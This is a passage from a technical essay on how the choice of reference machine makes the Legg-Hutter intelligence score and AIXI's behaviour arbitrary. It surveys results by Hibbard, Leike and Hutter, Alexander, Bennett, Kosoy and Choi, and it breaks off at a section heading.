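This is the probability that the agent receives the observations and rewards $e_1, \ldots, e_t$ if it takes the actions $a_1, \ldots, a_t$. AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward in $\xi$. As it acts, it shifts weight to the environments that have predicted its history best. An agent's score is its expected reward in $\xi$, so AIXI has the highest score by definition if AIXI and the score use the same prior.

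Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different reference machine could change agents' relative scores. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple, and suggested limiting the machine's number of states and symbols. They reported that the ranking of their simple agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine.

They also noted that changing the machine changes the weights by at most a constant factor. This bound is weak because scores only range from 0 to 1. If two machines can run each other's programs with seven extra bits, the factor can be as large as $2^7 = 128$, enough to turn a score of 0.9 into 0.007.

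### Giving one environment half the weight

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that some restriction on the machine is necessary, and published a shorter version in 2009. For any environment $\mu$, he builds a universal machine that treats programs as follows:

- The program 1 computes $\mu$.
- A program that starts with between 1 and $n$ zeros followed by a 1 never halts.
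- A program that starts with $n+1$ zeros runs the rest as an ordinary program.

The shortest program for $\mu$ is one bit long, so $\mu$ gets a weight of $1/2$. All other environments together get a weight of less than $2^{-n}$. Every agent's score is therefore half its expected reward in $\mu$, plus an amount less than $2^{-n}$.

Suppose $\mu$ is chess and $n = 7$. If Deep Blue has an expected reward of 0.9 at chess and the simple table-keeping learner has 0.1, Deep Blue scores at least 0.45 and the learner scores less than 0.06. This reverses Legg and Hutter's ranking. They could reply that this reference machine is not a natural choice, but they would then need to specify which machines are natural.

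AIXI can lose in the same way. Hibbard describes an environment that contains a table of everything AIXI might do in its first $n$ steps. During those steps, the environment gives AIXI no reward and gives some other agent the full reward. If the reference machine favours this environment and most of the reward comes early, the other agent can outscore the original AIXI.

Hibbard also questions whether short programs deserve more weight in a test. An agent trying to explain its observations has reason to prefer short programs because they are simpler explanations. But in a test, the programs are the environments the agent has to deal with, and longer ones tend to be harder. He concedes that the weights must approach zero, since there are infinitely many environments and the total weight is finite. On every machine, a finite number of environments therefore determine almost the whole score,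 and lucky early guesses in a few simple environments can count for more than skill in difficult ones.

### Making every agent score the same

A different choice of weights makes the score useless by giving every agent the same result. David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem states that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all finite problems. Hibbard proves a similar result for agents. He gives equal weight to all environments that have a fixed, finite number of states and never return to an earlier state. Every agent's score is then the average of the possible rewards, which is $1/2$ if the rewards are 0 and 1.

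The proof pairs environments that are identical except for the reward for one action in one state. An agent can reach that state only once, and it behaves the same way in both environments until then. Whichever action it takes there, there is a pair that differs only in whether that action earns a reward of 0 or 1. The agent therefore can't use past rewards to predict future ones.

Hibbard argues that the physical universe never returns to an earlier state either, because of the second law of thermodynamics. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. He concludes that a useful score must favour environments in which the past helps predict the future. He suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, since numbers describe much of the physical world.

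Hibbard could not directly build a universal machine on which all agents score nearly the same. The Legg-Hutter score counts each environment only once, by its shortest program, but his proof relies on counting many machines that behave alike. He noted that the construction would work if the score summed over programs instead of environments.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter built a machine of this kind in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), with weights that do sum over programs. They assume that each reward is between 0 and 1 and that there are finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards. The reward at step $t$ is multiplied by a weight $\gamma_t$. These weights have a finite sum, and dividing by it keeps scores between 0 and 1. An agent has a finite lifetime $m$ if $\gamma_t = 0$ for every $t > m$. Their construction requires a finite lifetime, but most of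 their other results do not.

Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The new machine $U'$ treats the first $m$ bits of a program as a mask $s$ and runs the rest on an ordinary machine $U$. Wherever the mask has a 1, $U'$ flips the agent's action before passing it on:

$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\; a_{1:t}) = U(p,\; a_{1:t} \text{ xor } s_{1:t}).$$

All masks are equally likely, so the environment receives random actions whatever the agent does. Even if the agent works out the mask's earlier bits, the next bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. All policies therefore have the same expected reward and the same score. Leike and Hutter call this weighting the indifference prior. An AIXI that uses it has no reason to prefer any action, so its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

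The machine is visibly odd because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. It also has to be chosen to suit the agent's lifetime, because the proof fails if the agent lives longer than $m$ steps.

### An example in which the first action decides the score

It is much easier to make particular agents score well or badly. By Lemma 1 of Leike and Hutter, if $\xi$ is a universal mixture and $\rho$ is any environment in the class, then $q\,\xi + q'\rho$ is also a universal mixture for any rational $q > 0$ and $q' \ge 0$ with $q + q' \le 1$, because every environment still has positive weight. A universal mixture can therefore put nearly all its weight on one environment.

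In their example, an environment $\nu$ depends only on the agent's first action. Action $\alpha$ leads to "heaven", which is a reward of 1 at every step forever, and action $\beta$ leads to "hell", which is a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = 0.999\,\nu + 0.001\,\xi .$$

An agent that starts with $\alpha$ scores more than 0.999, because it gets the full reward in $\nu$ and some positive reward in $\xi$. An agent that starts with $\beta$ scores less than 0.001, whatever it does later, and no agent scores in between.

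The AGI-rich language with $k = 10$ produces almost exactly these weights if $\nu$ takes the place of the AGI program.

Corollary 14 applies the example to the AIXI that is optimal for an ordinary mixture $\xi$. The environment is chosen so that this AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. If the environment has weight $1-\varepsilon$, this AIXI scores at most $\varepsilon$, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least $1-\varepsilon$.

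The choice of machine can thus affect the rarity of AGI programs in two ways. It determines how long the agents' programs are and, if AGI programs are defined by a high score, which programs qualify. With a threshold of 0.9 on the example's machine, a program that only repeats $\alpha$ is an AGI program. A definition that lists its test environments and their weights avoids this second dependence, but whoever writes the list must choose the weights.

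### Why a bad prior is worse for acting than for predicting

Changing the reference machine adds at most a constant to the total prediction error. A bad prior may cause many early mistakes, but the next bit arrives whatever the prediction was, and each mistake reduces the weight of the hypotheses that caused it.

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty \$10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note, except in the 13th round, when the questioner shoots any player who says yes. The first twelve rounds are the same as in a harmless version of the game. Legg and Hutter consider yes the intelligent answer in the 13th round because the harmless version is the simpler explanation.

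The reference machine determines which version is simpler. If the version with the gun has a much shorter program, AIXI will say no in the 13th round even when there is no gun. It then loses \$10 and never finds out that it was wrong.

AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour. Leike and Hutter explain that as AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of the future reward from that policy converges to the true value. Its estimates for actions it doesn't take may not converge.

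### The dogmatic prior

Theorem 7 uses this gap to make AIXI follow almost any policy. Choose a computable policy $\pi$, such as doing nothing, and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The dogmatic prior corresponds to the mixture

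$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

Suppose AIXI has followed $\pi$ so far and has the history $h$. Both $\nu$ and $\xi$ gave this history the same probability, so $\nu(h) = \xi(h)$. By Bayes' rule, the weight that AIXI now gives to $\nu$ is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The history cancels out, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI remains 99% sure that departing from $\pi$ leads to hell, even after a million steps.

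If AIXI departs, it expects no reward in the 99% case and at most the full reward of 1 in the other, so its expected reward is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \approx 0.0099 .$$

If AIXI keeps following $\pi$, it expects what $\pi$ would earn in the ordinary mixture from then on. As long as that is above 0.01, following $\pi$ is the only optimal choice, so AIXI deviates only when it expects to earn almost nothing by continuing.

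For example, suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI then earns an average of $1/3$ per bit, although it would earn $1/2$ by guessing at random. If the task is to choose among slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any machine that pays something, even if another pays far more. Leike and Hutter point out that the problem can also affect any other Bayesian agent whose environments react to its actions, if its prior can be reweighted freely.

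Because later rewards count for less, a finite number of early steps determines almost the whole score. For example, if each reward counts 5% less than the previous one, everything after the first 90 steps can change the score by less than 0.01. With a small enough $\varepsilon$, a dogmatic prior makes AIXI copy $\pi$ throughout these early steps, so AIXI's expected reward is nearly the same as $\pi$'s in every environment, even an uncomputable one (Corollary 8).

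A version of AIXI that tries to minimize its reward gets the lowest possible score. That agent is uncomputable, but a computable policy can get arbitrarily close to its score by storing that agent's early actions in a table. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this policy copies it, so it scores close to the minimum on the ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter call this result "Some AIXIs are Stupid" (Corollary 13).

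Conversely, for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which it scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum (Corollary 15). A score near the maximum isn't necessarily high, because the dogmatic prior works mainly by making the alternatives worse. If doing nothing has an expected reward of 0.3 in the ordinary mixture, no agent's expected reward is much above 0.3 once the threat of hell is included. Changing the earlier example so that doing nothing at the first step leads to heaven gives the idle agent a score of nearly 1.

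### How few extra bits it takes

One might expect a machine that has such effects to look heavily contrived. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds for the interpreters between each bad machine and the ordinary machine $U$:

| Prior | Interpreter for the bad machine on $U$ | Extra bits for ordinary programs on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime $m$ | $K(U) + K(m) + O(1)$ | $m$ |
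| Dogmatic, policy $\pi$ | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon) + O(1)$ | $\lceil -\log_2 \varepsilon \rceil$ |

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ordinary programs need only seven extra bits on the dogmatic machine, which is less than one character of text. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to one in a million raises this to 20 bits. The indifference prior requires far more extra bits: 1,000 for an agent with a lifetime of 1,000 steps.

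The other interpreter is also short if $\pi$ is a simple policy, such as doing nothing. The dogmatic machine can therefore pass the test that requires short interpreters in both directions, although the AGI-rich and AGI-poor languages fail it. To exclude the dogmatic machine, the test would need a limit on interpreter length so low that it would probably also exclude most pairs of everyday languages. The machine used for the AIXI that scores near the minimum may look more contrived, because $\pi$ may need a long program and $\varepsilon$ may have to be tiny.

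*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a third bad machine, built using the axioms of arithmetic, on which ordinary programs need no extra bits. It concludes that for AIXI "there can be no invariance theorem".

### What remains of AIXI's claim to be optimal

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter described AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined", in contrast to Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open. The 2015 results are hard to reconcile with this, because AIXI's prior is also left open. It depends on the choice of reference machine, and different choices can lead to opposite behaviour.

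Another result in AIXI's favor was Hutter's 2002 proof that it is Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property when the class of environments contains all computable ones. Suppose a rival does better than a policy $\pi$ in some environment. The two must then choose different actions after some history. Another environment replays that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever for the action $\pi$ takes and 0 forever for any other. The rival does worse than $\pi$ there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment.

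Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence but say it may still serve as a gold standard. The textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) still presents it as the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a bad universal prior can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

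Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score with AIXI as its upper bound and say that the universal prior is not an arbitrary choice, because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. That is a reason to give shorter programs more weight, but not to measure their length on one universal machine rather than another. The dogmatic machine also gives shorter programs more weight.

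### Cases in which a bad prior does no lasting harm

In some settings, such as ergodic Markov decision processes, an agent recovers from any prior. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. The process is ergodic if the agent can always get back to any state, so no mistake is permanent. Leike and Hutter cite Hutter's proof that an agent eventually performs as well as possible if its prior covers only such environments and it looks further and further ahead over time.

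This works because no environment in the class contains a hell. AIXI's prior includes environments that do, so a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI stuck even when the real environment is ergodic. This happens with the row of slot machines, where the agent could switch machines at any time without permanent harm.

Another exception is sequence prediction by an agent that cares only about its next reward. Suppose AIXI has learned the sequence well enough to see that $\pi$ is about to guess wrong. It then expects almost no reward from following $\pi$ at this step, so it departs from $\pi$ and guesses correctly. The reward it receives contradicts its belief that departing leads to hell, so that belief no longer constrains it. Leike and Hutter remark that no threat of hell can deter an agent this hedonistic. But such a short-sighted agent would never climb the playground slide, because climbing brings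 no reward until the following step.

### Exploration and what it costs

A more general remedy is to make the agent try actions that it doesn't currently think are best. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to AIXI starting to exploit what it believes before it has explored enough. Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis describes an agent called BayesExp, which adds exploration to a Bayesian agent. In every environment in the class and on every reference machine, the average gap between its expected reward and the best possible one shrinks to zero:

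$$\frac1t \sum_{k=1}^{t} \big(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^\pi\big) \to 0 .$$

Both values count only the rewards after the first $k-1$ steps. The guarantee allows some terrible outcomes, because it compares the agent only with the best it could still do from where it is. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable hell meets the guarantee perfectly, since every action there is equally good. To satisfy the guarantee, BayesExp also has to take actions it considers very likely to reduce its rewards or be dangerous.

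Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove a stronger guarantee for an agent they call AIQI. It predicts the future reward of each action without a model of the environment. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with probability $\tau$ it takes a random one. In the long run, the gap stays at or below a chosen $\varepsilon$ at every step, not only on average. They cite a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can achieve this for every $\varepsilon$ below $1/4$.

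The proof works for any prior that gives positive weight to a correct predictor of the agent's future rewards. This condition is hard to meet because those rewards depend on the agent's actions, which depend on its predictors. The known solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device.

The required exploration can be small. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the proof allows $\tau$ to be $1/10{,}000$. But if one of two buttons leads to hell, AIQI will press it by chance after about 20,000 steps on average, even if it knows where the button leads, and from then on it counts as optimal.

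An agent can explore more safely by handing control to a more competent mentor when it explores, as in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026). Over the first $T$ steps, the expected number of these exploratory steps is at most of order $T^{2/3}\log T$, so their expected share of all steps tends to zero. The choice of prior still matters, because a performance guarantee in the paper depends on the weight the prior gives the true environment.

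Rewarding the agent for exploring can backfire. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, or play with a display that shows random digits and colours. If it skips the inspection and hears nothing, it can never tell whether the alarm will still ring.

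Several standard exploration rewards make the agent choose the display. A reward for rarely seen observations does so whenever the agent maximises its total reward over 64 steps or more. A reward for surprising observations does too, because random digits remain surprising even when there is nothing to learn from them. Viteri and colleagues also prove that rewarding the total information gained about the environment, without discounting, favours better exploration whenever there are finitely many possible environments and each has positive weight. AIXI's prior covers infinitely many environments, so this result doesn't apply to it. They construct another score that works for any class of environments, but find limits on whether such scores can be computed.

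An agent's Legg-Hutter score still depends on the reference machine even if its exploration works perfectly in the long run. When later rewards count for less, the score depends mostly on the agent's early steps, before exploration can correct its beliefs. Exploration also doesn't change the weight that the test gives each environment. With 0.999 of the weight on the heaven-or-hell environment, BayesExp and AIQI would score below 0.001 if their first action were $\beta$, however well they acted afterwards.

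## Scores designed to reduce or replace the choice of machine

The Legg-Hutter score depends on the reference machine because the machine sets the weight of every environment. Some researchers have tried to limit this dependence by restricting the environments or the machines, and others have tried to avoid it by scoring agents in another way. Every proposal still involves a choice that others could make differently, though not always a choice of programming language.

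### A minimum size for environments

After proving that a single environment could receive half the weight, Hibbard looked for a score that no small group of environments could dominate. He first replaced Turing machines with finite-state machines, which have $n$ internal states and a table that gives the next state, observation and reward for each combination of state and action. Hibbard considers finite-state environments realistic because the physicist Seth Lloyd has estimated that the universe contains at most $10^{90}$ bits, which would make it a finite-state machine.

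The score covers all tables with at least $L$ and at most $H$ states:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{n=L}^{H} \frac{W_n}{|F(n)|} \sum_{f \in F(n)} V_f^\pi .$$

Here $F(n)$ is the set of tables with $n$ states, and $W_n$ is the total weight given to that size. The minimum size excludes tiny environments in which a lucky guess is enough to succeed. The maximum size makes the number of environments finite, so the weights no longer have to shrink as environments get more complex. Larger environments can count for more. Hibbard also lets the time limit depend on the number of states, which can give agents longer to learn a larger environment.

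The formula doesn't use a universal machine, but the choice of table format has a similar effect on the score. With two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are $40^{20}$, or about $10^{32}$, tables with ten states. At least $10^{20}$ of them describe the environment that always gives the same response, because their next states can be anything. An environment that needs all ten states has only 362,880 tables, one for each way of numbering the nine states after the first. The score counts every table, so it strongly favours simple environments, and another format would favour them by a different amount.

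Hibbard's final version uses programs in an ordinary programming language, with fixed memory and no recursion, and sets a minimum and maximum program length. The length limits alone would not stop someone from contriving a language to skew the score. If the score counts programs, a designer can take the AGI-rich construction and replace the AGI program with a test environment, so that nearly all programs within the limits produce that environment. The protection comes from requiring an ordinary language, and "ordinary" is as hard to define as "natural".

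### Environments as voters

Alexander (2019, *Intelligence via ultrafilters*) objects that environments with a complexity of at most 100 almost completely determine an agent's Legg-Hutter score, although almost all environments are more complex. The number 100 depends on the machine. If every program had to start with 101 extra zeros, no environment would have a complexity of 100 or less, but all the weights would shrink by the same factor and the ranking of agents would stay the same. The objection still holds on every machine with some threshold in place of 100, because a finite number of environments always accounts for almost all the weight.

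Alexander drops the weights and only compares two agents to decide which is more intelligent. He treats the environments as voters in an election. Each one votes for the agent that earns more total reward in it, or for a tie. A lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by pointing out that multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 gives an equivalent environment.

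The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with finitely many voters, no voting rule can meet two mild conditions unless one voter is a dictator. With infinitely many voters, there are other rules, and each corresponds to an ultrafilter, which is a collection of winning coalitions with these properties:

- For any set of voters, either that set or the set of all other voters wins, but not both.
- Adding voters to a winning coalition gives another winning coalition.
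- The voters that two winning coalitions have in common also form a winning coalition.

An ultrafilter can compare agents by treating environments as voters and specifying which sets of environments are winning coalitions. Agent A is more intelligent than agent B if the environments in which A gets more reward form a winning coalition. The ultrafilter is free if no single environment is a winning coalition by itself.

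Alexander wants to avoid a dictator because no single deterministic environment can measure intelligence. Whatever reward one agent earns in it, another can earn by blindly repeating the first agent's actions. This argument doesn't apply to random environments. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) prove in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* that, under weak technical conditions, any weighted sum over environments equals the agent's performance in one combined environment, up to a constant factor. The combined environment in effect picks one of the original environments at random, according to its weight, and runs it. Choosing a reference machine for the Legg-Hutter score is therefore much like choosing a single test.

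A free ultrafilter fully answers the complaint about simple environments, because no finite set of environments can affect the result. But if the universe has room for only finitely many environments, none that anyone could ever run would affect the result either. Alexander defends the use of infinity as a simplification, like the endless tape of a Turing machine. He adds that a chess champion on the sinking Titanic is arguably still good at chess, despite having no more games to play.

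The result depends heavily on the choice of ultrafilter. Suppose two agents act differently after some history. Infinitely many environments replay that history and then reward only the first agent's action, and infinitely many others reward only the second agent's. Every infinite set of environments belongs to some free ultrafilter, which then ranks the agents by how they compare in that set. If all computable environments are included, either agent can therefore be ranked as more intelligent. Leike and Hutter found the same freedom in the choice of machine.

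Alexander sees the ultrafilter as a single parameter that collects many arbitrary choices, such as how much later rewards should count and how much risk is acceptable. The drawback is that, as logicians have proved, nobody can write down an explicit example of a free ultrafilter the way they can write down a reference machine.

In return, he can prove theorems about intelligence that hold for every ultrafilter. For example, suppose a team acts as its first member would if the first observation is an even number, and as its second member would if it is odd. Replacing both members with more intelligent ones always makes the team more intelligent. The proof relies on the strange fact that, under any ultrafilter, either the environments with an even first observation or those with an odd one have no influence on the result.

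### Treating rewards and punishments alike

Leike and Hutter asked what properties a good reference machine should have. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest symmetry. They allow rewards from $-1$ to 1, so environments can also punish agents. Each environment $\mu$ then has a mirror image $\bar\mu$, in which every reward changes sign. A machine is symmetric if $K(\mu) = K(\bar\mu)$ for every computable environment $\mu$.

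Any prefix-free universal machine can be made symmetric, given a suitable encoding of histories. The new machine reads one extra bit at the start of each program for an environment, then runs the rest as before. If the bit is 1, it also reverses the sign of every reward. Each environment and its mirror image therefore have shortest programs of the same length.

Agents have mirror images too. The agent $\bar\pi$ acts as $\pi$ would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. On a symmetric machine,

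$$\Upsilon(\bar\pi) = -\Upsilon(\pi).$$

An agent that ignores rewards is its own mirror image, so its score equals minus itself and must be 0.

Alexander and Hutter argue that an agent $\pi$ and its mirror image $\bar\pi$ should have opposite scores. They start from a weaker property, that the two should never have the same score unless that score is 0. An agent that tosses a coin at the start and then acts as either $\pi$ or $\bar\pi$ is its own mirror image, so it must score 0. Its score should also be the average of the scores of $\pi$ and $\bar\pi$, so those two scores must be opposites. Alexander and colleagues later made this rigorous by proving that a mixture of agents always scores the weighted average of its members' scores.

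Symmetry rules out the machines on which doing nothing scores nearly 1, as well as machines that give every agent a positive score by favouring an environment that gives rewards unconditionally. The heaven-or-hell environment of the previous section also stops working, because action $\alpha$ leads to heaven there and to hell in its mirror image.

A single early reward can bring the problem back. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0.01, then 0.99 if the agent chooses $\alpha$ and $-0.99$ if it doesn't, and nothing after that. A symmetric machine can give this environment and its mirror image each a two-bit program and leave almost no weight for other environments. An agent that chooses $\alpha$ only if its first reward is positive earns 1 in the environment and 0.98 in the mirror image, so it scores about $(1 + 0.98)/4 = 0.495$. An agent that does the opposite scores about $-0.495$,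 however well it does in other environments.

Alexander and Hutter describe another contrived machine that is symmetric. It favours an environment that gives a reward of 0.01 and waits for the agent to enter the code of a program. The agent loses 0.51 for entering one and gains 1 if the program ever halts. If this environment and its mirror image dominate the score, no algorithm can determine for every agent whether that agent's score is positive or negative. Whether any symmetric machine avoids this is an open question.

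They also suggest that dependence on the machine could be an advantage, since there may be many kinds of intelligence. A machine on which chess environments have short programs would measure intelligence at chess. This makes sense for measuring particular abilities, but doesn't help decide which machine to use for measuring general ability.

### Weakness instead of length

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett thinks it is a mistake to score software on its own. In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he writes $f_1$ for the software, $f_2$ for the interpreter that runs it and $f_3$ for the world in which it succeeds or fails. Success depends on $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, so a different interpreter can make the same software fail. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), he compares the idea of a software mind to Descartes's theory that an immaterial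 mind controls the body through the pineal gland.

Bennett's alternative starts with the possible states of the world. A fact is the set of states in which it is true. The facts that a physical system can represent make up its vocabulary. A statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true at once, and a policy is a statement that restricts what the agent does.

The weakness of a statement is the number of statements that include all its facts, counting the statement itself. For example, suppose the vocabulary has two facts, $a$ and $b$, which can both be true. The possible statements are $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$ and $\{a,b\}$. Two of them include $a$, so $\{a\}$ has weakness 2, while $\{a,b\}$ has weakness 1. Weaker statements rule out less. If several policies fit the examples an agent has seen, Bennett's rule is to choose the weakest, whereas AIXI gives the most weight to the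 shortest explanations.

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) proves that all policies can be equally short if the vocabulary contains every possible fact, because any statement, however long, is then equivalent to a single fact that is true in the same states. He reports that in earlier experiments, choosing weak policies instead of short ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110–500%. He thinks short explanations usually work well because people and natural selection produce vocabularies in which weak, widely useful constraints have short descriptions. Obermeyer's proposal to fit a language to useful programs would produce such a vocabulary deliberately.

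But weakness depends on the vocabulary too. Suppose an agent has learned that a red, round fruit is good to eat and that a long, green one isn't. The policies "red" and "round" both fit these examples. If the vocabulary contains only "red", "round" and "long and green", both policies have a weakness of 2. Adding the word "chilli", for a fruit that is red but not round, raises the weakness of "red" to 3, so the rule selects "red". Adding "lime" instead raises the weakness of "round" to 3, so the rule selects "round", even though the agent's examples are the same. Ten extra words that can all describe the same chilli but no round fruit would raise the weakness of "red" to 1,025 and leave "round" at 2.

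Using the vocabulary of all possible facts would remove this choice, because the weakness of a statement would then depend only on the number of states in which it is true. But that number depends on how one divides the world into states. If "red but not round" covered two states instead of one, "red" would be weaker than "round". Bennett treats the states as basic features of the world, not as something a theorist chooses. Nobody has a list of them, however. _What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_ (Bennett, 2025) treats whatever determines the laws of physics as the interpreter and assumes that this interpreter is unknowable.

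His proof that weakness is the best guide also assumes that all tasks in a vocabulary are equally likely, on the grounds that nothing about the world makes one goal preferable to another. Treating tasks as equally likely is also a choice of weights, and the set of tasks depends on the vocabulary.

Bennett's approach has an advantage over an arbitrary reference machine because a robot's vocabulary is a physical fact about the robot. This helps when comparing policies for the same robot. But comparing robots with different vocabularies requires a common standard, and Bennett's is the vocabulary of all facts, which he says no physical system can attain.

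### Scores that measure rarity

Weakness is a count of statements. Two other proposals define intelligence by counting the alternatives that would have done as well.

In his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed measuring how small a target a process hits. One ranks all possible outcomes by preference and finds the share that are at least as good as the actual outcome $x$:

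$$\text{optimization power} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}} .$$

A Rubik's cube has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ positions, and only one of them is solved, so solving it takes about 65 bits of optimization power. If the only possible outcomes were "solved" and "not solved", it would take one bit. The score therefore depends on how one lists the outcomes.

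Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, applies the same idea to policies. In a simplified form, her definition is

$$g(\pi) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\big[\,V(\pi') \ge V(\pi)\,\big].$$

Here $V(\pi)$ is the expected utility of a policy $\pi$, averaged over possible environments, and $\xi$ is a distribution over policies, such as the one produced by running random programs. If one random program in 1,024 does at least as well as $\pi$, $\pi$ scores 10 bits.

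With this definition, the coin-flip probability of AGI programs and the intelligence of an AGI are the same quantity. Suppose an AGI program is one for which $V$ is at least $\theta$. If an agent only just reaches $\theta$, the programs that do at least as well are exactly the AGI programs, so

$$P(\text{AGI programs}) = 2^{-g}.$$

A score of 10,000 bits for this agent means the same thing as a coin-flip probability of $2^{-10{,}000}$ for AGI programs, so the score isn't independent evidence that AGI programs are rare.

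This score depends on the language in the same way as the probability. In the AGI-rich language with $k = 1$, an agent that only just qualifies scores at most 1 bit. With $k = 10$, it scores at most 0.0014 bits. In the AGI-poor language with $m = 100$, it scores at least 100 bits.

In the toy language for the Two Coins Game, always guessing 1 scores 1 bit. Swapping the codes 0 and 11111 raises the score to 5 bits, although the policy wins just as often.

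Kosoy's score is still more stable than the Legg-Hutter score in two respects. First, changing the language changes it by at most the length of an interpreter. If $U$ needs $c$ extra bits to run $V$-programs and $V$ needs $c'$ extra bits to run $U$-programs, the earlier bound on probabilities becomes

$$g_V(\pi) - c' \;\le\; g_U(\pi) \;\le\; g_V(\pi) + c .$$

Second, if everyone uses the same $V$ to measure performance, all languages rank the agents in the same order, because the number of policies that do at least as well as an agent can only fall as the agent's performance rises. But $V$ is an average over environments, and if a universal prior supplies the weights, the ranking depends on the reference machine for the same reasons as the Legg-Hutter ranking.

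An agent's score also can't exceed the length of its shortest program, because an agent always does as well as itself. If the cut-down version of AIXI takes 40,000 bits of code, neither it nor any agent it outperforms can score more than 40,000 bits. A realistic time limit removes this ceiling, because that program can't perform well within it.

### A definition based on growth

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, compares the number of different things a system can do with the length of its description. The intelligence density of a system $S$ is

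$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log_2 N(S)}{C(S)} .$$

$C(S)$ is the total length of the program and data that specify the system, such as the weights of a neural network. Unnecessary code lowers the density because $C(S)$ is the length of the actual system, not of the shortest equivalent one. $N(S)$ is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one hardly shortens the description of the other.

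Choi's main example is multiplication. A table of all 100 products of single digits takes about 700 bits, so its density is $\log_2 100/700$, or about 0.01. Adding the rules for long multiplication brings the total to about 800 bits. The system can then multiply numbers of any length, and for $n$-digit numbers $\log_2 N$ is about $6.6n$. Its density is about 8 for 1,000-digit numbers and keeps rising as the numbers get longer. Choi says a system "knows" a domain if its number of independent outputs grows without limit while its description stays the same length. A lookup table fails this test because it needs more entries to cover more inputs.

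Choi accepts that $C$ depends on the level of description. Storing a neural network's weights with 32 bits each instead of 16 halves the network's density, and describing a brain by its molecules instead of its synapses makes it a different system. He compares this to how nuclear physicists and chemists describe the same matter using different variables.

His test for knowing avoids the problem because it depends only on whether the density grows without limit. If a new language adds a 5,000-bit interpreter to the 800-bit multiplication program, the density at 1,000 digits drops from about 8 to about 1, but it still grows without limit. A language with multiplication built in would raise the density, but the test result would be the same. Changing the language in this way therefore can't turn a system that knows a domain into one that doesn't.

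The test achieves this by requiring very little. Choi's examples of systems that know their domains include an addition algorithm, a chess engine, a large language model and the human brain. The test can't separate AGI programs from the others without using the densities, which do depend on the language.

The formula also doesn't require correct outputs. Choi intends this, and calls a system that passes the test but gives wrong answers a "poorly calibrated generalizer". But a program that copies its input also produces an unlimited number of independent outputs from a fixed description. By the padding argument, a 30-bit copying program would account for about one in a billion long programs in a language that ignores surplus bits.

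## Counts and samples of random programs in real languages

Nobody has counted the AGI programs in any language, but researchers have counted programs that halt, compile, print a certain string or copy themselves. Even for these simpler properties, changing the language can move the share of programs with a given property from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Sometimes changing only how program length is measured can do the same.

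### Turing machines that fall off the tape

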